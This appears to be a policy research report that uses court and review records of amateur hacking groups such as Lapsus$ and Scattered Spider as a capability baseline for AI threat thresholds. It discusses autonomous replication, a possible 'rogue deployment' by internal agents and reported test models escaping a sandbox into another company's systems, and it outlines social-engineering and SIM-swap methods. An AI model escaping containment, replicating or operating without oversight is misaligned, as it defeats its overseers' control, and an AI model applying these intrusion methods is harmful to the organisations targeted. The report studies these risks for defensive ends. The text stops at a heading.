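# Documented intrusions by small amateur groups as a capability baseline for AI threats

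## The question, the terms and the records

Small groups of amateurs, some of them teenagers, have broken into companies that spend heavily on security. The best-known example is Lapsus$, a loosely organised extortion group that attacked dozens of prominent companies and government agencies between late 2021 and late 2022. The official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that studied serious security incidents, put the group's known membership at eight to ten and received no evidence of a link to any state. The group used no novel zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them), yet its attacks repeatedly succeeded against some of the best-resourced companies in the world. The Board asked how well-funded security programmes would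 hold up against crime syndicates and states if a loose group that included several juveniles could breach them so easily.

People who set safety limits for AI have reason to study what amateur attackers have done. By April 2026, twelve AI developers had published a frontier safety policy, a document that sets out levels of dangerous ability and the developer's response to each. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer applies safeguards chosen in advance if tests show that a model has crossed a defined level. A developer might set the level for hacking at what an experienced professional can do. But if people well below that standard have already done serious damage to well-defended companies, a model might do the same before it reached the level, and the safeguards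 would come too late.

Even leaving aside that the records favour intruders who succeeded, that inference needs care, because a skill that is modest for a teenager may not be modest for software. Holding a convincing conversation with a stranger and keeping up friendships with other hackers take no formal training, but they draw on abilities that most people have and an AI system may lack. Software also has advantages, since a current model holds far more information about code than most teenagers do.

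Risk analysts use the term "marginal risk" for how much a model raises risk beyond what people can already do without it. If teenagers can breach a large company without AI, a chatbot that teaches one more teenager to do it adds to an existing population of attackers, which is a familiar kind of harm. An agent that carries out the breach without the teenager is different, because the number of such agents doesn't depend on how many people take up hacking, and an arrest may not stop them.

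### Terms

"Small amateur group" here means one to about ten people without state backing, formal training or large funds, many of them teenagers or young adults. "Amateur" describes what they start with, regardless of what they achieve. Head counts can slightly understate the labour involved, because the groups that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied bought some of what they needed from criminal markets, and the sellers are not counted as members.

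An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent more narrowly, as one that also copes with uncertain outcomes along the way and works with little or no human oversight. The wider definition is more useful for studying crime because it also covers an agent that an amateur steers from step to step, but it requires establishing the amount of steering in each case.

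A human baseline is what people of a known skill and budget have achieved, used as a yardstick for an AI system. Researchers who build such baselines on purpose hold themselves to a stricter standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, calls for the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools, and for a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It concerns general ability, but the same logic applies here. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, also calls for disclosing how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, how long they had and what resources they could use. A court file contains very little of this information. It names the people whom prosecutors charged, but it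 seldom gives the hours they spent and cannot give the number of others who tried something similar and gave up. At best, it shows that people of roughly this kind carried out an intrusion like this at least once.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. To find out whether a model has reached one, developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm. The results mean little unless the evaluation specifies who would be doing the harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is the skill, money, access and equipment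 the actor already has, and AI may add rungs to it. The same model can therefore help a novice a great deal and an intelligence service hardly at all, or the reverse, depending on what each lacks. Zhang found that published policies are often vague about who the actor is.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. RAND, a US research organisation, measured it for hacking and found no statistically significant effect. Its participants worked with chatbots from August 2025 on "capture the flag" challenges, in which contestants break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, including people with technical backgrounds who had eight hours and AI help. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to AI agents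 available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge.

A study of uplift alone would have missed most of that change, because the person had stopped doing the work. By then, the relevant comparison is between the agent and the person. Unlike the companies that Lapsus$ attacked, though, the exercises had no defenders.

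### Why money, computing power and persistence

The choice of these three goes back to a definition from 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wanted to know how close AI agents were to keeping themselves going in the world without human help. Their organisation, METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", and an AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

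- earn money, whether by freelance work or by cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and scaffolding (the program that connects the model to its tools) on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer's control off the list, because they wanted a definition that would still be useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights. They worried that the risks from an AI system with all four abilities would be very hard to bound. It could spend its earnings on more copies of itself, and with thousands or millions of copies even a crude crime such as blackmail could do a lot of damage.

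Agents in 2023 fell far short of this. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks. The agents completed only the easiest. One harder task simulated deceiving a student who had agreed to take part, and the agent researched a different person with the same name. But the researchers warned that their tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would have this ability.

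Evidence since then is patchy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces results from the UK AI Security Institute in which two later models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and unevenly on other parts of replication. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflict. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers stronger systems, the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that agents in use inside those companies could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on its own without any human's knowledge, and that they had a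 motive to do so. Starting such a deployment is much easier than sustaining it against people who are trying to shut it down.

Human intruders offer a fairly direct comparison for earning money and obtaining computing power, but not for self-copying, because a person cannot install themselves on another machine. The nearest human counterpart to self-copying is persistence, which means keeping access, or keeping an operation going, after defenders or police respond. Persistence requires the adaptability in the 2023 definition, because the intruder has to notice that a method has stopped working and find another. It is separate from initial access, the first foothold inside an organisation's systems, and a group can be very good at gaining that foothold but poor at everything that comes afterwards.

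### RAND's five tiers of attacker

"Amateur" and "expert" need to be defined on a scale. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted hacking operations into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, to work out what it would take to protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full and applies them to the theft of research ideas. Each category covers operations up to roughly the capacity listed in its row.

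| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
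| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals (or an insider with fewer resources but real access) | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; no access, except for insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
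| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

RAND drew up the tiers in consultation with experts, as part of a study that included 32 interviews. It describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and their titles as illustrations, with the definitions taking precedence. It also acknowledges that a single scale combines factors that vary separately, such as money, skill, staff and existing access.

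Small amateur groups are hard to assign to a single OC level. Lapsus$ had about as many members as an OC3 operation, but a group without formal training or large funds looks more like OC1 or OC2 on the other measures. Even OC1 assumes some professional expertise, which a self-taught sixteen-year-old may lack. A developer will misjudge such a group by picturing an experienced crime syndicate because it has ten members, or a hobbyist working alone for a weekend because it is amateur.

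The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for OC1, including social engineering (deceiving people to get into a system) and the use of exposed login details. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attributed this mainly to human and process failures by defenders. That fits the Lapsus$ puzzle well, although the ratings are judgements, not counts of real attacks. In the original study, a rating referred to one operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, and RAND noted that the chance of at least one success rises when many operations are likely. A single breach by teenagers is therefore compatible with a low success rate for teenagers in general.

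### What each kind of record can establish

Most public knowledge of these groups comes from courts, official reviews and the companies involved. Indictments often give the most detail, including dates, sums and intercepted messages, but an indictment is an accusation. In US federal cases, a grand jury approves it after finding probable cause, normally without hearing from the defence. Its claims are not proved until the defendant admits them or a court finds them proved. This report presents claims that rest on an indictment alone as allegations.

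A guilty plea is much firmer evidence, because the defendant admits the offence, usually along with some account of the facts. But pleas often come out of bargaining, in which prosecutors may drop some charges, and conduct that appears only in the dropped charges remains an allegation. After a contested trial, a guilty verdict means the jury found every element of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt. Juries in Britain and the United States give no reasons, so a verdict establishes who committed the offence but not how difficult it was. In English law, if a defendant is unfit to stand trial, the jury decides only whether the person did the acts charged, and a finding that they did is not a conviction.

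A judge's sentencing remarks can be the most informative court document about a defendant's skill. After a plea or verdict, the judge explains what the defendant did, in what role and at what age. But the judge's purpose is to set a sentence, so the remarks cover harm and blame more closely than technique, and the loss figures may come from the victims' own estimates.

An official review can cover much more than a trial, but it proves less about any one person. For its Lapsus$ review, the Cyber Safety Review Board engaged with nearly 40 organisations and individuals and drew on about 130 public sources. It had no power to compel evidence, and some companies known to have been attacked declined to take part. The Board did not try to attribute any attack conclusively to Lapsus$. It treated several overlapping groups as one "class of threat actors", so Lapsus$ did not necessarily use every technique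 the review describes.

Company reports are indispensable because companies hold the logs, but companies also have reputations to protect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS relies in large part on OpenAI's preliminary account of what the models did. Such an account is good evidence that an incident happened, but weaker evidence of how much the developer could have foreseen.

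Courts in both countries also restrict what the public may learn about defendants under 18. The public record may therefore contain the least about the youngest members of a group, whose abilities would be the best evidence of how little skill was enough.

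## How small groups got in: the official review of Lapsus$

The Cyber Safety Review Board examined how Lapsus$ and similar groups got in and left questions of guilt to the courts. The rules that shield young defendants from publicity therefore hampered it less than they hamper people who rely on trial records. The Board had more difficulty getting victims to talk. It contacted 12 organisations that had already publicly disclosed an attack. Six briefed it or sent written material, four declined and two never replied. The rest of its evidence came from published material and from 28 other organisations, including the FBI, the Dutch police, Verizon and many security firms.

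The public material on Lapsus$ was unusually rich because the group sought attention. On an open Telegram channel, it announced its attacks to tens of thousands of followers and polled them on whom to attack next. A journalist had also seen some of its private chats. Quieter groups leave much less evidence, so the best-documented amateur groups may be more boastful than most.

Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, argues that Lapsus$ was the wrong subject for the Board. Greene led the drafting of the order that created the Board and later sat on it. Greene thinks the review produced good recommendations but no insight that only a government could have supplied, because security companies already knew the group well and had published a great deal about it. The review's footnotes support this, since many of the findings about method rest on a security company's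 blog post or a briefing from an unnamed company. The review and those posts should therefore not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### The group and its neighbours

A single security company reported in April 2022 that Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members. The group was based mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil, and some accounts trace it to two earlier criminal groups. Several members were teenagers. A British court later found that Arion Kurtaj, an 18-year-old from Oxford, had belonged to the group. Lanterman, a computer forensics specialist, discussed the finding in late 2023.

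Because members moved between groups, the Board also studied several groups besides Lapsus$. These included Yanluowang, which used ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays); Karakurt, which auctioned stolen data; and 0ktapus, known for a 2022 phishing campaign (phishing uses fake messages and websites to collect logins). The review rarely shows which methods the Lapsus$ teenagers used themselves.

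### What the attackers could do

Most of the Board's findings concern either the attackers' own skills or things they paid for, though the Board did not make this distinction itself. It matters for AI because an agent would need to have the skills itself, but would need money and a willing seller to get the rest.

The most important skill was persuasion, and most of the groups relied heavily on social engineering at every stage of an attack, including after they were inside. They posed as employees when they called a help desk and as the help desk when they contacted employees, in several languages. Some members of Lapsus$ also posed as the police to learn about people they wanted to extort. US law lets phone and internet companies hand over customer data immediately when someone's life is in danger, and the attackers sent them forged emergency requests.

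The Board also credited the attackers with a "remarkable understanding" of their targets' business and its weak points, much of it about suppliers. Large companies give outsourcing firms access to their systems so that contractors can handle customer support, and these firms may have weaker security than their clients. In January 2022 an intruder compromised one such contractor's computer and used it to reach the internal tools of a service provider, whose customers were the real target. Some of the companies that spoke to the Board had never considered their outsourcing firms as part of their own risk.

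Once inside a network, the attackers found passwords and internal instructions that employees had left in shared documents and chat messages. Current AI models are good at searching large amounts of office text, so this step would probably be easier for an agent than it was for a teenager.

The review gives less evidence of patience. The attackers did persist when refused. They kept returning to phone companies, and they sent some employees repeated login requests until somebody approved one. But the attacks were fast, and only some of the groups took steps to secure long-term access.

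The attackers generally used well-known tools, or the administrative software already on the victim's systems, instead of building their own. Every software flaw that researchers saw them exploit was publicly known and had a fix available. But one security company estimated that 40–60% of Lapsus$'s compromises involved exploiting the directory that holds a company's user accounts, which takes some understanding of corporate networks.

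### What they bought

Brokers sell working logins to company systems, supplied by malware that steals passwords from infected computers. The Board found that a few thousand dollars was enough to start a low-skill attack with these logins, and that such attacks worked even against well-defended organisations. On RAND's scale, that sum is beyond an OC1 budget but well within OC2's budget of $10,000.

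Criminals also paid for control of phone numbers. Many companies used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires something besides a password, and sent the extra code by text message or voice call. The code reaches whoever controls the number, so criminals had victims' numbers moved to their own phones, a fraud known as SIM swapping, and often paid insiders to do it. The Board heard of shop employees who did so for as little as $500 to $1,000, and Lapsus$ advertised up to $20,000 a week for help from inside phone companies. The advertisement suggests that the group valued a week of this access at more than the entire budget of an OC2 operation, though it does not prove that anyone received that much.

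Some of the groups paid brokers with cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from other victims. A group without savings could therefore use the proceeds of one intrusion to fund another, and in principle an AI agent could do the same. Reputation may also have mattered in these markets. Researchers told the Board that attacks on famous targets raised Lapsus$'s standing among other criminals, and an agent would start with no such reputation.

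These groups could often buy logins instead of doing the technical work of gaining initial access. An evaluation that gives an agent no budget and makes it find its own way into a network therefore requires more skill than these groups often needed. An agent could fail such a test and still be able to do much of what Lapsus$ did.

### Whether "low skill" is the right description

Security companies often described Lapsus$ as unsophisticated. Two reports the Board cites, by Tenable and SecurityScorecard, use the word in their titles, and the Board's own remark about low-skill attacks is consistent with that description. But the Board also called the group unique for its "effectiveness, speed, creativity, and boldness". Researchers told the Board that the wider set of attackers mixed simple methods with advanced technical knowledge, and that some attacks appeared automated.

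Hackers without formal training may also have years of practice by their late teens. One security researcher had seen a Lapsus$ member post about breaking into networks at the age of 11 or 12. In studies the Board cites, hackers usually start between the ages of 10 and 15 and learn mainly through online forums and by making video-game cheats.

However, the review's most technically impressive examples are difficult to credit to teenagers with any confidence. The Board noted that some attackers had better toolkits than others, but it pooled their activity, so these examples may come from people who had nothing to do with the younger members of Lapsus$. The 40–60% estimate is one of the few technical findings specific to Lapsus$, and the Board presents it as an example of attackers exploiting well-known weaknesses.

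The Lapsus$ attackers knew much more than beginners, but they did not need to discover new software flaws (zero-days). A capability threshold set at finding zero-days is therefore higher than anything these intrusions required. If a developer tests only whether its model helps complete beginners, it is studying people who start with much less skill than Lapsus$ had.

### What stopped them

Lapsus$ failed against some targets, and the type of multi-factor authentication made a large difference. Codes sent by text message or voice call were the weakest, because an attacker could take over the phone number or talk the employee into giving up the code. Apps that ask the user to type in a number shown on the login screen were stronger. Physical security keys, and the equivalent technology built into phones and laptops, were the strongest. They respond only to the genuine website and give the employee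 no code to read out to a caller, whether human or AI.

The review describes one attempt that failed because the targeted accounts had additional safeguards. Lapsus$ had targeted a US phone company and tried to use its access there against the mobile accounts of FBI and Defense Department personnel. The Board's evidence is a journalist's report on screenshots that the attackers had shared among themselves.

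Organisations that quickly noticed suspicious account activity were also especially resilient. One organisation with monitoring already in place disabled the affected tools and locked its source code against changes while it dealt with the intruder.

The attackers sometimes joined the channels that a victim's staff were using to coordinate their response, and in one case they took over a shared screen and deleted resources while the staff watched. Organisations that had set up a separate means of communication beforehand could respond without the attackers watching. Victims with a practised response plan generally recovered faster, and one that already knew its local FBI office was able to pass on information that led to an arrest.

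The Board found that costly software for protecting individual computers did not effectively protect employees' logins against deception. It also agreed with several experts it heard from that advanced products cannot replace basic upkeep, such as installing updates. Training seems to have helped. After a campaign aimed at almost 100,000 employees and contractors, one company received more incident reports, and its staff became dramatically better at recognising simulated phishing.

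These findings rank the defences, but the Board could not say how often each one worked, because it had evidence from only half of the victims it approached and published no count of failed attacks. The companies that did not take part may also have fared worse than those that did. The ranking is still useful for thinking about AI, because a faster intruder leaves defenders less time to detect and respond, whereas a physical key is no weaker against an attacker who works quickly.

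### What has changed since the review

This human baseline depends on the defences in place in 2021 and 2022. If companies and phone carriers have since closed the routes that Lapsus$ used, an AI agent would now need more ability to get the same result than the teenagers had. The Cyber Safety Review Board made ten recommendations, and its *2023 Year in Review* (2023) lists the government action that followed in the next few months.

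| What the Board asked for | Follow-up that the Board listed |
|---|---|
| Regulators should act against SIM swapping | A federal rule for phone carriers, adopted in November 2023 |
| Government should help organisations move to logins without passwords | Guidance in October 2023 from two federal agencies on the technology gaps that slow adoption |
| Organisations should report attacks promptly | A White House proposal in September 2023 to make federal contractors report incidents quickly |
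| Outsourcing firms and their clients should write shared security duties into contracts | None |
| Congress should explore funding programmes that steer young people away from cybercrime | None |

Britain and the Netherlands already ran programmes of the last kind, but the Board found no notable ones in the United States. The year-end list also mentions the September 2023 attacks on the casino companies Caesars and MGM, which came a month after the review and used similar techniques.

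The Board's phone recommendation made the most progress. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, adopted its rule, its chairwoman cited the recommendation. The Board cannot have been the only cause, because the FCC had announced a draft in July 2023, before the review was public. Carriers must now securely confirm a customer's identity before moving a number, and must tell the customer immediately about any request to move it. In December the FCC (2023) also warned carriers about their duty to protect customers' accounts, and linked the warning to the Board's findings.

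The Board had asked for more than the FCC's rule requires. It wanted technology companies to start moving away from text-message codes at once, but carriers may still use these codes to check a customer's identity. The rule only encourages them to add a stronger method, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). The Board also wanted carriers to report regularly how many fraudulent swaps occurred. The rule, *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud*, requires carriers to keep records but not to send them to the agency regularly. EPIC, a privacy group, applauded the FCC's response but asked it to make carriers report fraud. Without published figures, outsiders have no good way to tell whether it is harder to get into companies through SIM swaps than it was in 2022.

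The rule that the FCC (2023) published in the Federal Register took effect on January 8, 2024, but the FCC delayed several provisions indefinitely because they involved collecting information and needed a separate review. Carriers had until July 8, 2024 to comply with most of the others, according to the trade site Commsrisk. Trade associations then asked for more time, and the FCC granted part of their request, according to American Legal Blogger's *FCC grants partial waiver of SIM swap port out fraud compliance deadlines* (2024).

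The Board no longer has any members. The Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025, midway through an investigation of Chinese hacking, and Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the seats were still empty in November 2026. The Board had hoped that Congress would give it a limited power to compel evidence, but Greene was still arguing for such a power in September 2025.

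Lawmakers have proposed successors that would cover AI. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a federal board that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill in November proposed a board that would cover both cyber incidents and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Without such a board, the most detailed accounts of intrusions by AI agents will probably keep coming from the companies that built the agents.

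## Money: what the groups took and what they failed to collect

Lapsus$ demanded payment from companies it had broken into, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group rarely followed up on its demands. Its record is therefore much better evidence that it could break into companies than that it could make money from doing so. METR's definition of autonomous replication includes earning money, and an AI agent that relied on crime for its income would have to get paid as well as break in.

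Criminal cases against other young hackers help fill this gap. US prosecutors have a reason to work out the sums, because federal sentencing guidelines base the punishment for fraud largely on the amount lost. The table covers six operations. The claims in the two rows marked "alleged" have not been proved in court.

| Operation | Access gained | People | Money obtained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
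| Theft from a Manhattan cryptocurrency company, 2019 | The company's accounts and computer systems | Joseph O'Connor and others | About $794,000 | Guilty plea; five years in prison, which also covered O'Connor's part in the Twitter takeover |
| Twitter takeover, July 2020 | Internal tools and about 130 accounts | At least four people charged | About $117,000 from a scam, plus sales of accounts | Guilty plea by O'Connor |
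| Phishing campaign, 2021–2023 | At least a dozen companies | Tyler Buchanan and four co-defendants | Over $11.6 million, from individuals | Prison terms of two to ten years |
| Scattered Spider intrusions, 2022–2025 (alleged) | About 120 networks, including those of at least 47 US organisations | Thalha Jubair and an unknown number of associates | At least $115 million in ransoms | Authorities seized about $36 million; Jubair still wanted in the US in June 2026 |
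| PowerSchool extortion, 2024 | Records of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers | Matthew Lane; others took part in a related extortion | A ransom, after a demand for about $2.85 million | Guilty plea; four years in prison |
| Jewellery retailer, May 2025 (alleged) | The company's network and some of its data | Peter Stokes and probably others | Nothing, after a demand for about $8 million | Extradition to the US in 2026 |

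### Twitter: great access and a small return

On July 15, 2020, hackers took over about 130 Twitter accounts belonging to politicians, celebrities and musicians, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack*. Prosecutors charged a 19-year-old, a 22-year-old and a juvenile within about two weeks, and later charged O'Connor, who was 21 at the time of the takeover.

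The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated because some of the accounts belonged to cryptocurrency companies it regulates. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020) summarises the department's report. The hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to work in the company's IT department and talked four of them into giving up their logins. Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time, and the regulator judged its access controls and monitoring inadequate.

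The hackers used the stolen accounts, which included those of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, to promise to double any bitcoin people sent them. CNN (2020) reported that the federal complaint listed about 415 transfers worth $117,457.58, while Cooley gives a total of over $118,000. The average transfer was about $280, and the scam brought in roughly $900 per stolen account.

The scam's takings fell short partly because four cryptocurrency firms (Coinbase, Square, Gemini and Bitstamp) quickly blocked their customers' attempts to send money to the scammers. Cooley does not give the value of the blocked transfers, so it is unclear how much more the scam would otherwise have earned. The scam also depended on strangers believing an implausible offer, which control of Twitter's tools could not guarantee.

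The group made more than the $117,000. Some of the hackers also sold access to accounts, and O'Connor agreed to pay $10,000 for access to one account, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*. The department gives no total for these sales.

The amount stolen is also a poor measure of how dangerous the access was. The New York regulator was less concerned about the stolen bitcoin than about the coming presidential election, because the ease of the attack showed that someone could have used Twitter to interfere in the election. A capability threshold based only on money would rank the Twitter takeover below a routine theft from one cryptocurrency investor.

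O'Connor's earlier crime shows that intruders can take much more when the victim holds the money. O'Connor was 19 in spring 2019 when he and others broke into a little-known Manhattan company that provided digital wallets to cryptocurrency exchanges. They stole about $794,000 belonging to two of its clients, nearly seven times what the Twitter scam took. The two sums are easy to confuse because a single judge sentenced O'Connor for both crimes in 2023.

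### The phishing campaign: companies as a route to individuals

Buchanan, a Scot who was 19 when the scheme began, and four co-defendants also took money from people who held cryptocurrency. Between September 2021 and April 2023, they and others sent hundreds of text messages that appeared to come from the recipients' employers or those employers' suppliers. They defrauded at least a dozen companies this way, according to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026). The victims and intended victims included phone companies, technology companies and outsourcing firms.

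The $11.6 million came from individuals across the United States. Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*, reported from the prosecutors' account that Buchanan admitted using information stolen from the companies to identify people with cryptocurrency and get into their accounts. The group didn't need any company to agree to a ransom, but it had to work out which of the stolen information led to money and then carry out a second set of thefts. An agent that could breach a dozen companies but not complete these further steps would have earned nothing.

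After Buchanan's guilty plea in April 2026, the government's total for the thefts was "at least $8 million" (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). By the sentencing on November 17, the official total had risen to over $11.6 million. Both figures are minimums, and neither includes what the companies spent on dealing with the intrusions.

There is no reason to assume that the five defendants split the money equally, which would have given each about $2.3 million. The US Department of Justice also refers to "other individuals" without saying how many there were. Martin lists prison sentences of ten years for Noah Urban, six for Buchanan, 45 months each for two others and two years for the fifth. These differences may partly reflect the defendants' roles, but they don't show how the money was divided.

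### Ransoms, paid and unpaid

The largest sum in the table has the weakest proof. In September 2025, US prosecutors accused Jubair, a 19-year-old Londoner, of taking part in about 120 intrusions from May 2022 onwards, when he was 15 or 16. Victims paid him and his associates more than $115 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*. Krebs calls the charging document an indictment, but the department calls it a complaint. A complaint is an earlier step, in which an investigator swears to the facts and a judge, rather than a grand jury, decides whether they amount to probable cause.

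In June 2026 Jubair pleaded guilty in London to conspiring to attack the computer systems of Transport for London, which runs the capital's public transport. The plea is strong evidence that Jubair could help disrupt a large organisation, but it doesn't prove anything about the American ransoms.

Even if the $115 million is correct, it is hard to use as a baseline for a small group. The US Department of Justice attributes the attacks to Scattered Spider but does not say how many people belonged to the group or shared the money. If there were more than about ten, the group does not meet the definition of a small amateur group. The average is slightly less than $1 million per intrusion, but the department does not say how many victims paid. A few very large payments and a hundred failures would produce the same average as many modest payments, but would imply a very different level of skill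 at extortion.

The cases also overlap, so adding up the sums from each announcement would count some of the money twice. Krebs reports that prosecutors allege Jubair took part in the 2022 phishing campaign to which Buchanan pleaded guilty. In the case against Stokes, prosecutors attribute more than 100 intrusions and about $100 million in ransoms to Scattered Spider, and these must largely be the same attacks and ransoms as in the other cases.

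Stokes, a dual citizen of the United States and Estonia, was 17 or 18 at the time of the alleged intrusion in May 2025. Prosecutors say Stokes and probably others broke into a luxury jewellery retailer's systems, copied data and demanded about $8 million in cryptocurrency. The retailer's security staff removed the intruders from the network, and the company paid nothing. It still lost at least $2 million through disruption, investigation and repairs, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group "Scattered Spider" Arrested in Finland*.

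If the allegations are true, this is the clearest example in the table of a group that broke in but was not paid. It also shows that the size of a demand is poor evidence of ability, because anyone who has stolen some data can ask for $8 million.

Lane, a college student in Massachusetts, did better at collecting money. In 2024 he used stolen login details to enter the network of a company that provides software to schools. The US Department of Justice's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025) does not name the company, but CyberScoop's *PowerSchool hacker sentenced to 4 years in prison* identifies it as PowerSchool. PowerSchool paid after receiving a demand for about $2.85 million and a threat to publish students' and teachers' personal details, including Social Security numbers and medical information.

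Earlier that year, Lane had agreed with others to extort $200,000 from a telecommunications company over data previously stolen from it. When the company questioned whether paying would end the threat, Lane answered that his group had the only copy of the data, and threatened the company's executives and employees. The company's doubt was reasonable because a victim can't check that a thief has deleted every copy. CyberScoop reported that several school districts that used PowerSchool later received further demands linked to data stolen from PowerSchool, even though PowerSchool had already paid. It is not clear whether whoever made those demands had any connection to Lane.

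Extortion differs from cryptocurrency theft because it works only if the victim decides that paying is better than refusing, and victims can take advice, stall or call the police. An AI agent might write persuasive messages, but it would face the same trust problem as Lane. Victims might trust it even less, since they could not know who controlled it or how many copies of the data it had made.

### What a total leaves out about each person

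A ransom total is the amount victims paid to everyone involved. It is often much larger than what any one member received, and it does not subtract what members spent on the operation. Groups of this kind paid for logins and insiders' help, so some of the proceeds went to people who never appear in the charges.

Courts add figures for forfeiture and restitution, which measure different things. Forfeiture takes the proceeds of a crime from the offender. Restitution compensates victims for what they lost, so it can be far more than the offender ever had.

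Lane's case shows the difference. The judge ordered him to pay $14,075,540.58 in restitution, nearly five times the ransom demand in the PowerSchool case. He had forfeited almost $161,000 that investigators traced to his crimes, while about $3 million in proceeds was still missing, according to court documents cited by CyberScoop. Prosecutors said the money he returned was barely one percent of the loss he had caused. Treating the restitution order as a measure of income would overstate what the 20-year-old made, while counting only the forfeiture would understate it.

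Urban's case is better evidence of how much one person held. A court in Florida ordered him to forfeit about $4.8 million in assets, including cryptocurrency, and to pay $13 million in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Palm Coast Hacker Sentenced To 10 Years In Prison*. Given Urban's age, the assets probably came mostly from crime, but they may have changed in value after the thefts. The Florida case may also have included thefts outside the campaign to which Buchanan pleaded guilty.

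In July 2024, the authorities seized about $36 million in cryptocurrency, equal to almost a third of the alleged ransoms, from a server that they say Jubair, then 18, controlled. Even if he controlled the server, he may have been holding money for others. Prosecutors can link the server to only part of the payments from at least five victims. They also allege that Jubair kept about $8.4 million out of their reach during the seizure.

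O'Connor's finances are the best documented but still confusing. He agreed to forfeit $794,012.64. In *Director of Public Prosecutors v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors*, a High Court judgment in London, Hill (2025) described this as the amount O'Connor had personally obtained. Yet it matches the full value of the 2019 theft, and the US Department of Justice says only that "a portion" of the stolen cryptocurrency reached an account he controlled. A US judge separately ordered him to pay victims $2,187,716.21.

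British authorities then sought more of his cryptocurrency, worth about £4.14 million by November 2025. Hill ordered its recovery after finding that it more likely than not came from unlawful conduct. The police could not trace it to its original source, so nobody can assign it to a particular intrusion. It is worth more than his American forfeiture and restitution orders combined, and many times the proceeds of the Twitter scam. The crimes prosecutors can prove may therefore account for only a small part of what a hacker has made.

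Part of that value came from rising prices. The cryptocurrency stolen in 2019 was worth about $794,000 at the time and more than $1.6 million when O'Connor was sentenced four years later. The holdings in the British case gained more than £1 million between April 2024 and November 2025. When an official figure has no valuation date, some of the amount may reflect price rises after the theft rather than the thieves' skill.

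### The Binance theft, for scale

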